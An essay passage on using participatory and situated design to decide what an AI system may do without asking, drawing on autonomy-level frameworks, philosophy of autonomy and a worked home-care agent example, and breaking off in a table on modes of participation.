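# Participatory and situated design for deciding what autonomy should mean in an AI system

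## What autonomy means for a person and for an AI system

In participatory and situated design, the people who will live with a system help make the decisions about it, based on where and how it will actually be used. Designers have worked this way since the 1970s, at first on computers in factories and newspapers. When an organisation introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the same approach can be used to decide what the system may do without asking and what people keep for themselves to decide. Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues in a chapter of *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025, by van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues) that people have to negotiate their expectations in each setting, rather than derive the design from a general principle such as respect for human autonomy.

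The word "autonomy" has several meanings, which makes the discussion harder than it needs to be. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Roudaut and colleagues, 2023) reviewed thirty years of research on human-computer interaction. Researchers had applied "autonomy" and "agency" to things as different as the sense of control, material independence and identity, and it was unclear how far these uses were compatible. At least two meanings need to be separated. Human autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern their own life, by holding beliefs of their own and being able to act on them. System autonomy is the extent to which developers design an AI system to act without a person's involvement.

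### Human autonomy

The philosopher Carina Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) begins with the inconsistent use of "autonomy" in policy documents. The European Commission's expert group on AI lists respect for autonomy as the first of its four ethical principles, and takes it to rule out unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation. Other guidelines use the word for human control over machines, and some leave it undefined. Protecting voters from targeted manipulation requires different measures from giving a passenger authority over a driverless car, so a policy maker cannot tell from the word "autonomy" alone which measures to adopt.

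Prunkl divides human autonomy into two conditions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons are their own and do not result from manipulative or distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

AI can damage authenticity through manipulation, which targets weak points in a person's decision-making, often covertly. Prunkl counts the recommendation systems of search engines and social media among the highest current risks of this kind. AI can also damage authenticity less obviously, through adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to restricted options. If an algorithm selects in advance what a person sees, the person may come to want what is on offer, and automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions, may strengthen the effect.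 Deception is also a danger because people need adequate information to judge well. Prunkl gives the example of algorithmic selection amplifying conspiratorial content.

AI systems can also threaten agency. A racially biased algorithm can keep patients from health care, and large-scale surveillance can restrict basic liberties. People who routinely hand medical or financial decisions to a system may lose the competence to make them. Prunkl also lists paternalism, which means overriding a person's will with good intentions. She thought fully paternalistic AI was mostly a future concern, but noted that health apps had already raised the issue.

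Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, for whom a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Watching what users do is therefore not enough to find out whether a system has damaged their authenticity. Someone has to give them the chance to reflect and then ask whether they endorse what they did. To assess a system's effect on agency, somebody must first settle which options and freedoms count as essential and which trade-offs between them are permissible. Prunkl wants those trade-offs made explicit and citizens informed of them, but much of the case for participatory design is that citizens should also share in the decision.

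*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* sets out a fuller model, which also includes other people's duty to respect a person's autonomy, the recognition they actually give, the person's self-respect, and the material, legal and cultural resources on which autonomy depends. These additions matter when people depend on others. An old man may be able to decide when he gets up but have no say in it because his family and the staff have stopped asking him. Prunkl's agency condition covers his loss of the option but does little to account for the disrespect of not being asked.

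### System autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. An agent is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as a computer or the web. The user is whoever issues the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent. The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

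To show the differences, Feng and colleagues keep the agent's model, its tools and the user's request the same. The model can operate a computer's graphical interface, and the tools are for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | The user's role | What happens to the request | What the user can do |
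|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and proposes code while the user analyses data. | Direct everything; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises reports; the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the user decides to skip it. | Edit the agent's work, or take over any task at any time. |
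| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the research, asking which literature to explore further and checking its references with the user. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take control directly. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without inviting comment and picks the datasets itself. It stops for a login, for an access key and to confirm the format of the report. | Set in advance which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them. |
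| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, changing its approach whenever it meets an obstacle. | Read the activity log, or use an emergency off-switch. |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user about the report at both. At level 3 it may ask what kind of report the user wants, while at level 4 it has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks only for a yes or a no. Feng and colleagues warn that users with little else to do in the approver's role may approve without looking, and that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential.

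The main point of the exercise is that all five versions are equally capable agents. Feng and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Developers, by contrast, often treat autonomy as a result of growing capability. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions (Prunkl uses the term differently). A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. This distinction is useful for people who want a say in a system. If the level of autonomy is a choice, they can ask who made it and have it changed, without asking for a less capable system.

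Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. An agent without the skill to finish the tasks alone would fail the first round whatever level its developers intended, so the result partly reflects capability.

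Researchers also disagree about whether the level belongs to the system at all. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous, multidimensional and partly dependent on where people deploy the system. Dahlin's *And say the AI responded?* (2023) reports fieldwork in which people ascribed autonomous features to an AI system in some situations and denied it those features in others. In Dahlin's analysis, how people and the system engaged with each other in practice mattered more than the formal delegation of tasks. Feng and colleagues partly share this view, suggesting that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and that a new tool or a changed environment invalidate the certificate. A level is therefore best read as a statement of what the developers intend for a given use, which may differ from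 what happens in practice.

### Whether one kind of autonomy displaces the other

Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* that a machine can gain autonomy without a person losing any, and illustrates this with an example that involves no AI. Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Prunkl sees no loss of autonomy here, because nobody forced Sarah to ask him or to eat what he bought. Delegation is compatible with autonomy as long as it is voluntary and rests on informed consent.

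Suppose Sarah uses an AI agent that orders her groceries every week without asking, which is close to level 5. If she chose the agent, knows how it picks the food, and can stop using it when she likes, she gains time for things she cares about more. An agent that made her approve every item would serve her worse. Now suppose instead that her health insurer requires her to use the agent and limits it to a list of approved foods. The agent still orders without asking, but Sarah has lost a say in what she eats. The agent has the same level of autonomy in both cases, but it increases Sarah's own autonomy in the first and reduces it in the second.

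Prunkl's argument depends heavily on the word "voluntary", and she addresses the objection that Sarah might really have had no time to shop and no choice but to ask. She answers that everyone depends on other people and on technology, and that what matters is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This is plausible, but it leaves open who judges the legitimacy. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls leave a similar gap when they propose that humans should freely choose which decisions to delegate and be able to reverse the choice. Prunkl points out in a footnote that "humans" might mean users, operators or citizens, and that each reading leads to radically different demands on design and governance.

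### Expectations about autonomy

What people consider theirs to decide depends on the setting. Udo Pesch, a technology ethicist and the editor of *Design for Human Autonomy*, observes in the book that the same person is a driver, an employee, a patient and a customer at different times, and can decide different things in each role. To describe what a person can decide in a role, his chapter uses two questions from the philosopher Joel Anderson: what gets a person autonomy, and what does autonomy get them? The example is a driving licence. A person must meet a condition to get one, and may then drive wherever they want.

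In *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014), Anderson treats being autonomous as a status that people claim, grant to one another and dispute. On this view, arguments about who counts as autonomous are arguments about the merits of whole packages of thresholds, entitlements, rules and institutions. His examples include physician-assisted suicide and financial support for senior citizens.

Pesch recasts the questions for designers, asking what range of activities people expect a setting to cover and what authority they expect to have over decisions within it. An expectation about autonomy then includes both what people think is theirs to decide and what they accept that the system or another person decides. A train passenger expects to choose the destination and accepts that the driver sets the speed, but in a taxi the same passenger may also expect a say in the route. Pesch's version leaves out part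 of Anderson's first question, because both of its questions concern what people may do once others have accepted them as competent. In care or schooling, the dispute is often about whether to accept them as competent at all.

### Situated action and participatory design

The term "situated" comes from the work of Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) contrasts two ways of navigating the open sea. A European navigator charts a course from universal principles and tries to stay on it. When something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that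 all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully people plan it. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it too. Her case study was a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that people's actions reflect a plan the machine can recognise. The machine was insensitive to its users' particular circumstances, which Suchman considered both a central resource of the design and a fundamental limitation. An instruction to an AI agent, such as "ask before any important change", is a plan in her sense, and someone still has to judge in each case whether a change is important. A situated decision about autonomy is therefore one that people work out within a particular practice and that depends on that practice.

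Suchman's study explains why designers need to know the setting, but it does not show that the people in the setting should have power over the design. That claim has its roots in Scandinavian labour politics. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) recounts how the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union in the early 1970s on an agreement that gave unions rights in the design and introduction of workplace technology. A Swedish project called DEMOS followed later in the decade. Union members at a locomotive repair shop had objected to the times that a new computerised planning system allotted to their tasks. Working with researchers, they concluded that the real problem was the system's assumptions that the work needed little skill and that planning belonged to management. The union then drew up its own principles for bargaining. In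 UTOPIA, which began in 1981, Nordic graphic workers and researchers designed tools for newspaper page make-up. Specifications based on interviews had not worked well, so the group tried out the future work with mock-ups, including a wooden mouse and a cardboard laser printer. In participatory design, as this approach is called, the people whom a system will affect share in the design decisions.

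The record of these projects is mixed, by the participants' own account. Looking back on UTOPIA in 2000, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues wrote in *Co-operative Design* that they valued the experience and the methods more than the pilot system installed at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. They also wrote that in the early 1980s in general, unions came to understand the technology better and laws and agreements changed, but the work itself did not become much more rewarding. The early projects also had support that many later ones lack. Kuhn and Winograd note that agreements between labour and management guaranteed the workers' representatives significant control over the outcome. In *Participatory AI* (2025), Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues want to revive the tradition now that software automates intellectual work. They focus mostly on systems that developers adapt from large general models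 for a particular field, because they see no realistic way for a community to take part in training the large models.

### An early statement of the question

On 15 April 1996 the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum held a one-day workshop called "User Autonomy: Who Should Control What and When?" *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), the workshop description, tells the story of a colleague they called Jim, who had welcomed video-conferencing into his office. The first session went very well, but afterwards he discovered that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He attached an index card to the camera, which he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

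Friedman and Nissenbaum defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), the later report on the workshop, lists four ways a system can undermine it. The system may lack a function that users need, as with the missing switch, or be too complex for them to use as they wish. It may also hide how it works. For example, a mail filter could perform very well without its user knowing what rules it used to delete messages. Finally, the system's sellers may describe it inaccurately.

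One case from the workshop was US Navy training software that taught students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the plant well. The Navy wanted a single procedure, and it had good reasons, since crews rotate and a fixed sequence is easier to carry out under stress. There were also good reasons to let students explore, since equipment breaks. The report concludes that "autonomy is situated". Pekkas Lehtio, a workshop participant, described how designers bring in end users only after all the major decisions have been made, and the report recommends involving users early and throughout the design process.

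The participants did not think that more control for users is always better. Safety may require limits to guard against malice or poor judgment, and a standard interface can save people from relearning each machine. Software agents were already part of the discussion. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997), in *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, proposed user autonomy as a criterion for judging agents, alongside competence, reliability and trust. Their concern throughout was with the user, rather than with others affected, such as a visitor to Jim's office, who would also have been on camera but had no index card to flip.

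### A home-care agent

AI agents now act in settings where several people have a stake but only some are users. For example, a home-care organisation might introduce an agent that reorders clients' medication when the supply runs low, reschedules visits when a care worker is ill or delayed, and alerts relatives when something seems wrong, such as when a client has not taken her pills.

The AI system affects four people. The client is an old woman who lives alone and wants to keep doing so. Her daughter lives in another town and worries about her. A care worker visits most mornings and knows that the client sometimes skips a pill before church because it makes her dizzy. The coordinator at the organisation's office schedules the visits and is accountable for missed ones.

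Each of them has unwritten expectations about autonomy. The client thinks she should decide who hears about her pills, but her daughter expects to hear at once. The care worker accepts that the coordinator decides which clients she visits, but expects to choose the order of her morning round herself. The coordinator would happily let the agent move visits by itself, as long as every client still gets one.

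The five levels help describe the agent's design, but the level that applies differs for each person. If the coordinator must approve every moved visit, the agent runs at level 4 for the coordinator. The client learns of the new time from a message on her phone. She has not asked the agent for anything, cannot refuse anything it does, and lacks even the off-switch that Feng and colleagues give the observer at level 5.

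## Why a general principle of autonomy does not settle a design

The home-care organisation could adopt the principle that its agent must respect the client's autonomy, and the programmers would still not know what the agent should do when she skips a pill. They could sincerely try to follow the principle by making the agent keep quiet, because the client's health is her own business. They could just as sincerely make it alert her daughter, because the client may have to leave her home if she falls ill, and she wants most of all to stay there.

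### Alfrink's argument

Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, gives a short argument for settling such questions with the people involved. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- People understand autonomy differently in different contexts.
- They therefore have to negotiate their expectations about autonomy in the setting itself.
- So designers cannot simply derive interventions that apply everywhere from abstract norms, and have to involve people in the design process.

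Alfrink states the need to negotiate as a condition ("if it is the case that...") and does not defend it. Variation between settings does not by itself make negotiation necessary, because a designer could study each setting closely and adapt the system to it without giving anybody a say. One possible further reason is that people know things about their setting that an observer would miss, as the care worker knows about the client's dizziness before church. Another is that people are entitled to share in decisions about their own lives, whether or not this improves the design. If only their knowledge mattered, a thorough interview would be enough, but an entitlement to share in the decision would require more.

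The argument is one of five criticisms Alfrink makes of the usual approaches to AI ethics, which address autonomy through principles such as transparency, explainability, accountability and human control. He also objects that they focus on individuals, although a person's capacity for self-government depends partly on institutions and social norms. They tend to present autonomy as universal, although its meaning varies. They can let majority norms dominate, when design should make room for a range of "autonomies". Finally, ideas of autonomy change with technology. Alfrink suggests that if people get used to calling computers autonomous, they may come to think differently about human autonomy.

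Other technologies give some support to the claim about change. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, recalls that people felt Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, invaded their privacy even when it was not recording. Designers then had to consider the privacy of spaces as well as of information. Stephen Rainey, a contributor to the book by van de Poel and colleagues, describes devices that turn brain signals into speech using a language model that predicts words. The predictions speed up speech but may differ from what the speaker meant, and Rainey thinks users' expectations of what autonomy is may become fluid as a result.

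Alfrink derives seven principles from his criticisms and calls them preliminary. Three concern the design process. Designers should consider how AI is changing people's understanding of autonomy, examine the actual effects of particular systems, and make room for stakeholders to negotiate their expectations. The other four describe features the finished system should have: a way for people to override it, information that makes its operation transparent, an interface that does not manipulate, and support for collective autonomy. The chapter is two pages long and does not apply the principles to a particular system.

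### From a value to a requirement

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, explains in more detail how designers get from a value to a design. They first have to conceptualise the value, which means defining or analysing it to clarify its meaning, and then specify it by translating it into norms and design requirements for a particular context. Van de Poel considers conceptualisation largely independent of the context and specification dependent on it.

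He illustrates conceptualisation with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, users need an interface where they decide who sees what, and the app needs a database to record their decisions. Privacy can also mean that information flows according to the norms of its setting, so that a patient's data may go to her doctor but not her employer. Designers who hold this view must establish the norms beforehand and build them in. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) likewise argue in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that different conceptualisations of a value lead to different design requirements, and that people often overlook this.

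The same exercise works for autonomy. Pesch distinguishes three conceptions of it: agency, the capability to make intentional decisions; freedom, choosing without outside interference; and responsibility, being able to give reasons for one's choices. For the missed pill, these lead to three different agents. An agent designed for agency would make sure the client had noticed the pill and could still take it, perhaps with a spoken reminder. One designed for freedom would tell nobody without her permission. One designed for responsibility might ask her why she skipped it and keep a note of the dizziness for her next visit to the doctor.

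An organisation that has picked a conception of autonomy still has to work out a design. If it picks freedom, it must decide whether a note to the care worker counts as interference, and whether it matters that the pill is for the client's heart rather than for hay fever. A specification that looks sensible in general may also fit one setting and not another. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for farming technology, suggests that a system meant to foster autonomy should always reveal the available options, provide information about them and show their pros and cons. That may suit a farmer deciding when to irrigate, but an old woman would probably want to switch off an agent that presented the pros and cons of every pharmacy before each refill.

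The philosopher Henry Richardson gave an influential account of specification in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). When people are unsure what a norm requires, or when two norms conflict, they make the norms more specific until it is clear what to do. For example, the home-care organisation might accept that clients decide who hears about their health, and also that it must protect clients from serious harm. It could then specify that the client decides who hears about a missed pill, except that the agent tells the care worker if the client misses her heart medicine two days running. The two-day limit can't be deduced from either norm, and setting it doesn't require weighing privacy against safety on a common scale. In *Moral Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson explains that people can revise a general principle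 in light of a particular judgement, or the judgement in light of the principle, until the two support each other.

Specification became popular in medical ethics, where respect for autonomy is one of four widely used principles, all too abstract to settle many cases. Furlan (2024) argues in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* against relying too heavily on specification, because nobody can list all the exceptions to a moral rule. For example, the two-day rule would give the wrong result if the client's doctor had told her by telephone to stop taking the medicine. If Furlan is right, a more careful rule written before the launch cannot replace judgement afterwards.

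Nothing in this account so far requires the client to take part, so an ethics committee could specify her autonomy for her. Richardson's later work comes closer to negotiation. Cruft (2023) summarises it in *Moral powers and the moral community*. A person who holds an indeterminate right and a person who has the matching duty first work out together how to respect it. Their solution must then find wider social acceptance, and eventually the moral community as a whole ratifies it. The client and the coordinator might work out in this way what her say over visiting times amounts to. But others must accept and ratify the result, so Richardson's account does not support leaving everything to the local setting.

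In practice, researchers often decide for themselves what a principle requires of a design. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews 37 studies that applied value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, to AI. Most of the technical work in these studies involved translating values into requirements, but researchers rarely described a structured method for this. In one study, the researchers acknowledged that more than one translation is usually possible. Cociancig and Heuer also cite an earlier review of 17 projects outside AI, in which the technical work relied on the researchers' expertise and rarely drew on stakeholders' input. This is a better reason for participation than variation alone, because somebody has to use judgement to complete a design that a principle leaves open, and it is fair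 to ask why that should be the researchers.

### How far meanings differ

Of the 161 papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, only 58 explicitly defined autonomy or agency, and in another 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. Eighty papers dealt only with what people could materially do, and 46 only with how people experienced autonomy or agency. Fifty emphasised independence from others, while 54 emphasised how people rely on one another.

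These differences can reverse a design decision. In one of the reviewed studies, people with mild cognitive impairment accepted blocks or vetoes on risky websites so that they could keep browsing independently in the longer term. A designer would count the veto as a loss of autonomy when considering the next click, but as a gain when considering the next few years. Other studies suggested that doing things for themselves supported people's sense of self in supported living, and that making a decision without carrying it out themselves could leave people with less agency. An agent that reorders the home-care client's pills exactly as she wishes may still take away a task she likes to do herself.

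Bennett and colleagues conclude that autonomy currently works as a vague umbrella concept. They would keep the concept but recommend that researchers state which aspect of it they mean and study how the aspects are related. Their review supports Alfrink less than it may seem to, because it covers what researchers wrote, and researchers can be vague about something on which the people in a setting agree. Clearer definitions would also remove part of the vagueness without any negotiation.

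Interviews with workers give a closer view of what people who live with a system expect from it. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 workers in the United States at their workplaces, for about an hour and a half each, and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. Six worked in healthcare, five worked in finance, and the other five used systems that scheduled work, allocated resources or made recommendations on matters such as hiring. The workers shared many concerns, but explanation and control meant different things to them depending on what the system did.

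| What the AI system did | What an explanation was for | What control meant |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted: suggested diagnoses or flagged findings for clinicians, who decided | Checking the suggestion against their own reasoning | Adjusting the support to their expertise |
| Decided: approved or refused loans, leaving bank staff to tell the customers | Telling customers why, and what might change the outcome | Correcting a decision that had missed relevant circumstances |
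| Directed: assigned work, or made recommendations that staff had to justify departing from | Understanding and disputing recurring patterns | Challenging the rules by which the system allocated work |

A radiologist, for instance, wanted the system to warn him when it might perform less well because of the quality of a scan. A loan officer had seen two people in very similar situations get opposite decisions, and could do little more than apologize to the one who was refused. A crew member at a multinational chain wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. Explaining a single shift would not have answered that question, which supports Alfrink's complaint about approaches that deal only with individuals.

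Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to how authority and accountability were divided. The bank staff had to answer for the system's decisions, while the clinicians answered for their own. A general requirement to explain decisions or keep people in control therefore leaves much of the design open. People may not have to negotiate the rest, however. If workers' needs depend on the system's role, a designer could identify the role and look up the needs.

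Differences within each role count against this shortcut. Experienced clinicians wanted brief signals, while trainees needed fuller reasoning. Among the people whose work a system directed, a supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system broke everything for everyone else, while others saw mainly their own assignments. Role and line of work are also confounded in the study, because all the clinicians had systems that assisted them and all the finance workers had systems that made decisions. Lee and colleagues interviewed only workers, so they did not learn what patients or loan applicants expected.

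Treating one group's idea of autonomy as everyone's can also hide differences. Pesch cites van Grunsven and Roeser's *AAC Technology, Autism, and the Empathic Turn* (2021) for the view that many designs for disabled people rest on an "ableist" account of autonomy. Such designs help people to live as much as possible like those without a disability, even if they have developed other ways of running their lives. Van Grunsven and Roeser write mainly about communication devices for people who cannot use their natural voice, such as tablets that speak. A standard handbook advises designers to organise the devices' stored messages around a conversation that opens with greetings and small talk and closes with a farewell. Van Grunsven and Roeser argue that such devices can push autistic users into norms that are foreign to them. They describe a video in which Mel Baggs, an autistic blogger who did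 not speak, used a device to explain that humming, rocking and moving a hand through running water were part of their native language.

Van Grunsven and Roeser also describe interviews about how children felt about their wheelchairs. Big handles undermined the children's personal autonomy, presumably because handles encourage other people to push. A designer could easily have added the handles to make the children more mobile. Van Grunsven and Roeser rely on arguments and personal testimony, which show how this kind of mistake arises but not how common it is. The examples also complicate Alfrink's emphasis on context. A child in a wheelchair and the adult pushing it are in the same setting but may expect different things, so a designer who knows the setting well may still get the child's expectations wrong.

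### What general norms can still do

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, gives a reason to doubt that autonomy is so local, because it holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness for their well-being. Bennett and colleagues mention one framework, METUX, that uses the theory to give guidelines for design. But a shared need does not necessarily give designers rules that hold everywhere, because people can satisfy it in different ways, as they do with food. In this theory, autonomy also differs from having choices, which only make it easier for people to find activities that fit their values. A client who has happily left her schedule to others for years may feel no less autonomous. However, if the need is universal, a local agreement cannot prove that it has been met. A workplace where people feel constantly controlled is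 failing them even if they all signed the agreement.

Law also settles some questions for everyone. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative influence, even where the people in a particular office or home might accept it. The EU's data protection regulation relies on informed consent, which van de Poel connects with the conception of privacy as control. Legislators have therefore partly chosen a conception of privacy for the whole EU. They did not consult the home-care client, but she can rely on the right without having to persuade her coordinator, which matters a good deal because she depends on the coordinator's goodwill.

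People in a weak position may also agree to their own domination. At a meeting about the agent, the client might agree that her daughter should hear about every missed pill because she fears that her daughter will otherwise move her into a care home. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and be morally unacceptable. He therefore proposes that people examine together whether there are good reasons for the values they hold, rather than taking stakeholders' values at face value or leaving the choice to designers.

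Such an examination may be hard where the work encourages consent. Víctor Muñoz Sanz, an urban designer who also contributed to the Delft book, draws on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who argued that managers secure control by giving workers an illusion of choice within tight restrictions. Muñoz Sanz applies the idea to automated greenhouses, where workers wear devices that record data and performance rankings make them compete. People may also have adapted their preferences to the few options they had. Asking them whether they feel autonomous is not a complete safeguard, because a system can increase the feeling of autonomy without giving anyone more control, as Bennett and colleagues point out.

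Alfrink's own list also contains general rules. He wants the same four features, such as an override, in every system, and his demand for negotiation also applies across settings. This is consistent with his objection, which is only to *simply* deriving designs from norms, because each feature still needs specifying. An override in the home-care agent could let the client cancel a message to her daughter, let the care worker restore her usual round, or let the coordinator shut the whole system down. The coordinator's override could defeat the client's. But because Alfrink wants an override in every system, whether to include one is not open to negotiation.

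The objections allow an intermediate position, in which a general norm sets minimum requirements and people in the setting decide the rest. The home-care agent, for example, might be required never to deceive the client and always to let her find out what it reports about her. She, her daughter and the staff would then decide together which reports it makes, to whom and when.

This concedes a lot to those who want general standards. The floor is meant to protect some people in the setting from others, so they cannot be the only ones who set it. Legislators, courts or experts also have to be involved, and they need a conception of autonomy that applies beyond a single home. A higher floor leaves less to negotiate. If the law required a client's written permission for every report to a relative, the family could discuss whether she should give it, but not whether the agent needed it. Much of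 the disagreement is therefore about how high the floor should be. A company that supplies one general-purpose system to thousands of organisations will have reason to settle more through common rules.

Minimum protections also need specifying. A ban on manipulation, for example, does not settle whether the agent's reminder to take a pill may mention that the client's daughter worries about her. That is an honest reason to take the pill in one family and emotional blackmail in another. The people concerned cannot lift the ban, but they can help designers tell the difference.

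### When a general rule is enough

Care workers and frail clients may not have much time to negotiate, so it makes sense to reserve negotiation for the questions that need it. A rule that no agreement could set aside does not need to be negotiated. For example, the agent must not pretend to the client that it is a human care worker, even if her daughter and the staff all think this would calm her.

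Designers can test other proposed rules by asking people in different positions, and in more than one setting, what the system should do in a few concrete cases. They ask each person separately, so that the client does not have to answer in front of her daughter. If the answers match and nobody objects to the result, the rule is specific enough to apply. A rule that every microphone must have an off switch would very likely pass, because Jim, who had to sew a felt bag for his, would want the same thing as the home-care client. A rule that the agent alerts relatives when something seems wrong would fail, because the client does not think that a pill skipped before church is something wrong.

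Some disagreements need no negotiation because each person can have what they want. If one client likes spoken reminders and another prefers text, the designers can provide a setting. A setting cannot resolve a disagreement about the order of the care worker's morning round, because visiting one client earlier makes another wait for breakfast.

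## Deciding what is open to negotiation and who has the final say

Before the home-care organisation invites anyone to discuss its agent, it should write a mandate, which states what the participatory process may decide and how far the result binds the organisation. Otherwise the client might spend an afternoon explaining why her daughter should not get alerts, and then learn that the organisation has already promised them to relatives.

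### What belongs in a mandate

*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers dealing with AI systems, recommends a similar document, called "terms of reference", that sets out the scope, timeframe, authority and boundaries of the deliberation. A separate charter records the rules for running meetings, the standards of evidence and the fallback procedures. A mandate for decisions about autonomy has to be more specific than this.

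The mandate should say whether participants may refuse the system altogether. If the organisation has already bought the agent and intends to use it, the organisation should admit this at the start. If refusal is possible, the mandate should describe what would happen instead. Without the agent, the coordinator would keep phoning clients one by one whenever a care worker was ill, and some clients would wait all morning.

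The mandate should also list which functions and limits are open to negotiation. The organisation might let participants decide which visits the agent may move without approval and who hears about a missed pill. This list can easily be too narrow. If participants may discuss only who hears about a missed pill, the organisation has already decided that the agent will watch for missed pills.

Some limits come from law or safety. For example, the agent is not allowed to change a dose because that is a doctor's decision. The organisation should name the law or hazard behind each limit, so that participants can check whether the limit needs to be as broad as the organisation thinks.

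The mandate has to specify who decides if people fail to agree, and that choice affects the negotiation from the beginning. Suppose the client and her daughter cannot agree about alerts. If the coordinator decides after a deadlock, both will try to persuade the coordinator. If the agent sends no alerts until the client consents, the daughter has to persuade her mother. If it sends alerts until everyone agrees to stop, the client has to persuade the others, and she may give up.

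Finally, the organisation needs a budget for participants' time and for changing the software afterwards, since an agreement is worth little if nobody can afford to implement it. It also needs to know the project's dates, most importantly the last one on which the supplier can still make changes.

Developers often leave the division of authority vague, which is another reason to write it down. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveys 112 papers on AI agents intended for social good. Two language models labeled the titles and abstracts of 177 candidate papers and agreed on an agent's level of autonomy in 68% of cases, compared with 83% for the type of agent. Nemkova and colleagues recommend that developers justify the level of autonomy they choose, and that affected people help decide whether a system should exist.

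### Deliberating before anyone builds the system

That last decision has to come early, because people rarely abandon a system they have paid for. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues offer public agencies a procedure for making it. They trace many failures of AI in public services to decisions made at the beginning, such as how an agency formulated the problem. To find out what people should discuss at that stage, they worked with leaders, AI developers and frontline workers at four public agencies in the United States, and with advocates from three community groups.

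The result is a structured set of questions for discussing a proposed system, covering its goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, the limits of the data and the model, and how the organisation would govern it. For the home-care agent, the discussion of goals might start from the coordinator's wish to reduce missed visits. A care worker could then point out that most missed visits happen because there are too few care workers, which better scheduling would not fix.

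*To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends a similar order of work. An agency first identifies the most pressing problems it and its constituents face, then looks for possible solutions. It evaluates whether AI could be a viable solution only after these steps, and then compares the alternatives. It also documents the decision and explains it to the public. An agency that works in this order is less likely to start with a supplier's product and look for a use for it.

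Both procedures still require someone with the authority to decide whose answer counts, because frontline workers and agency leaders may answer the same question differently. Kawakami and colleagues developed their questions with the people likely to use them, so the questions probably fit the work, but this does not show that an agency would drop a proposal its leaders wanted.

### Four modes of participation

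How much people can decide depends on how they participate. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions of participation, from user-centred design to participatory democracy, and grouped the forms of participation into four modes. The table applies these modes to the home-care agent's alerts.

| Mode | What people do | What the client could do about the alerts |
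|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences, for example by ranking options | Rank her daughter, the care worker and the office as recipients. The organisation decides what to do with the ranking. |
| Include | Discuss options that others have defined | Argue for one of several alert rules that the designers have prepared. |
| Collaborate | Help create the candidate designs | Propose a rule of her own, such as ignoring a pill skipped before church. |
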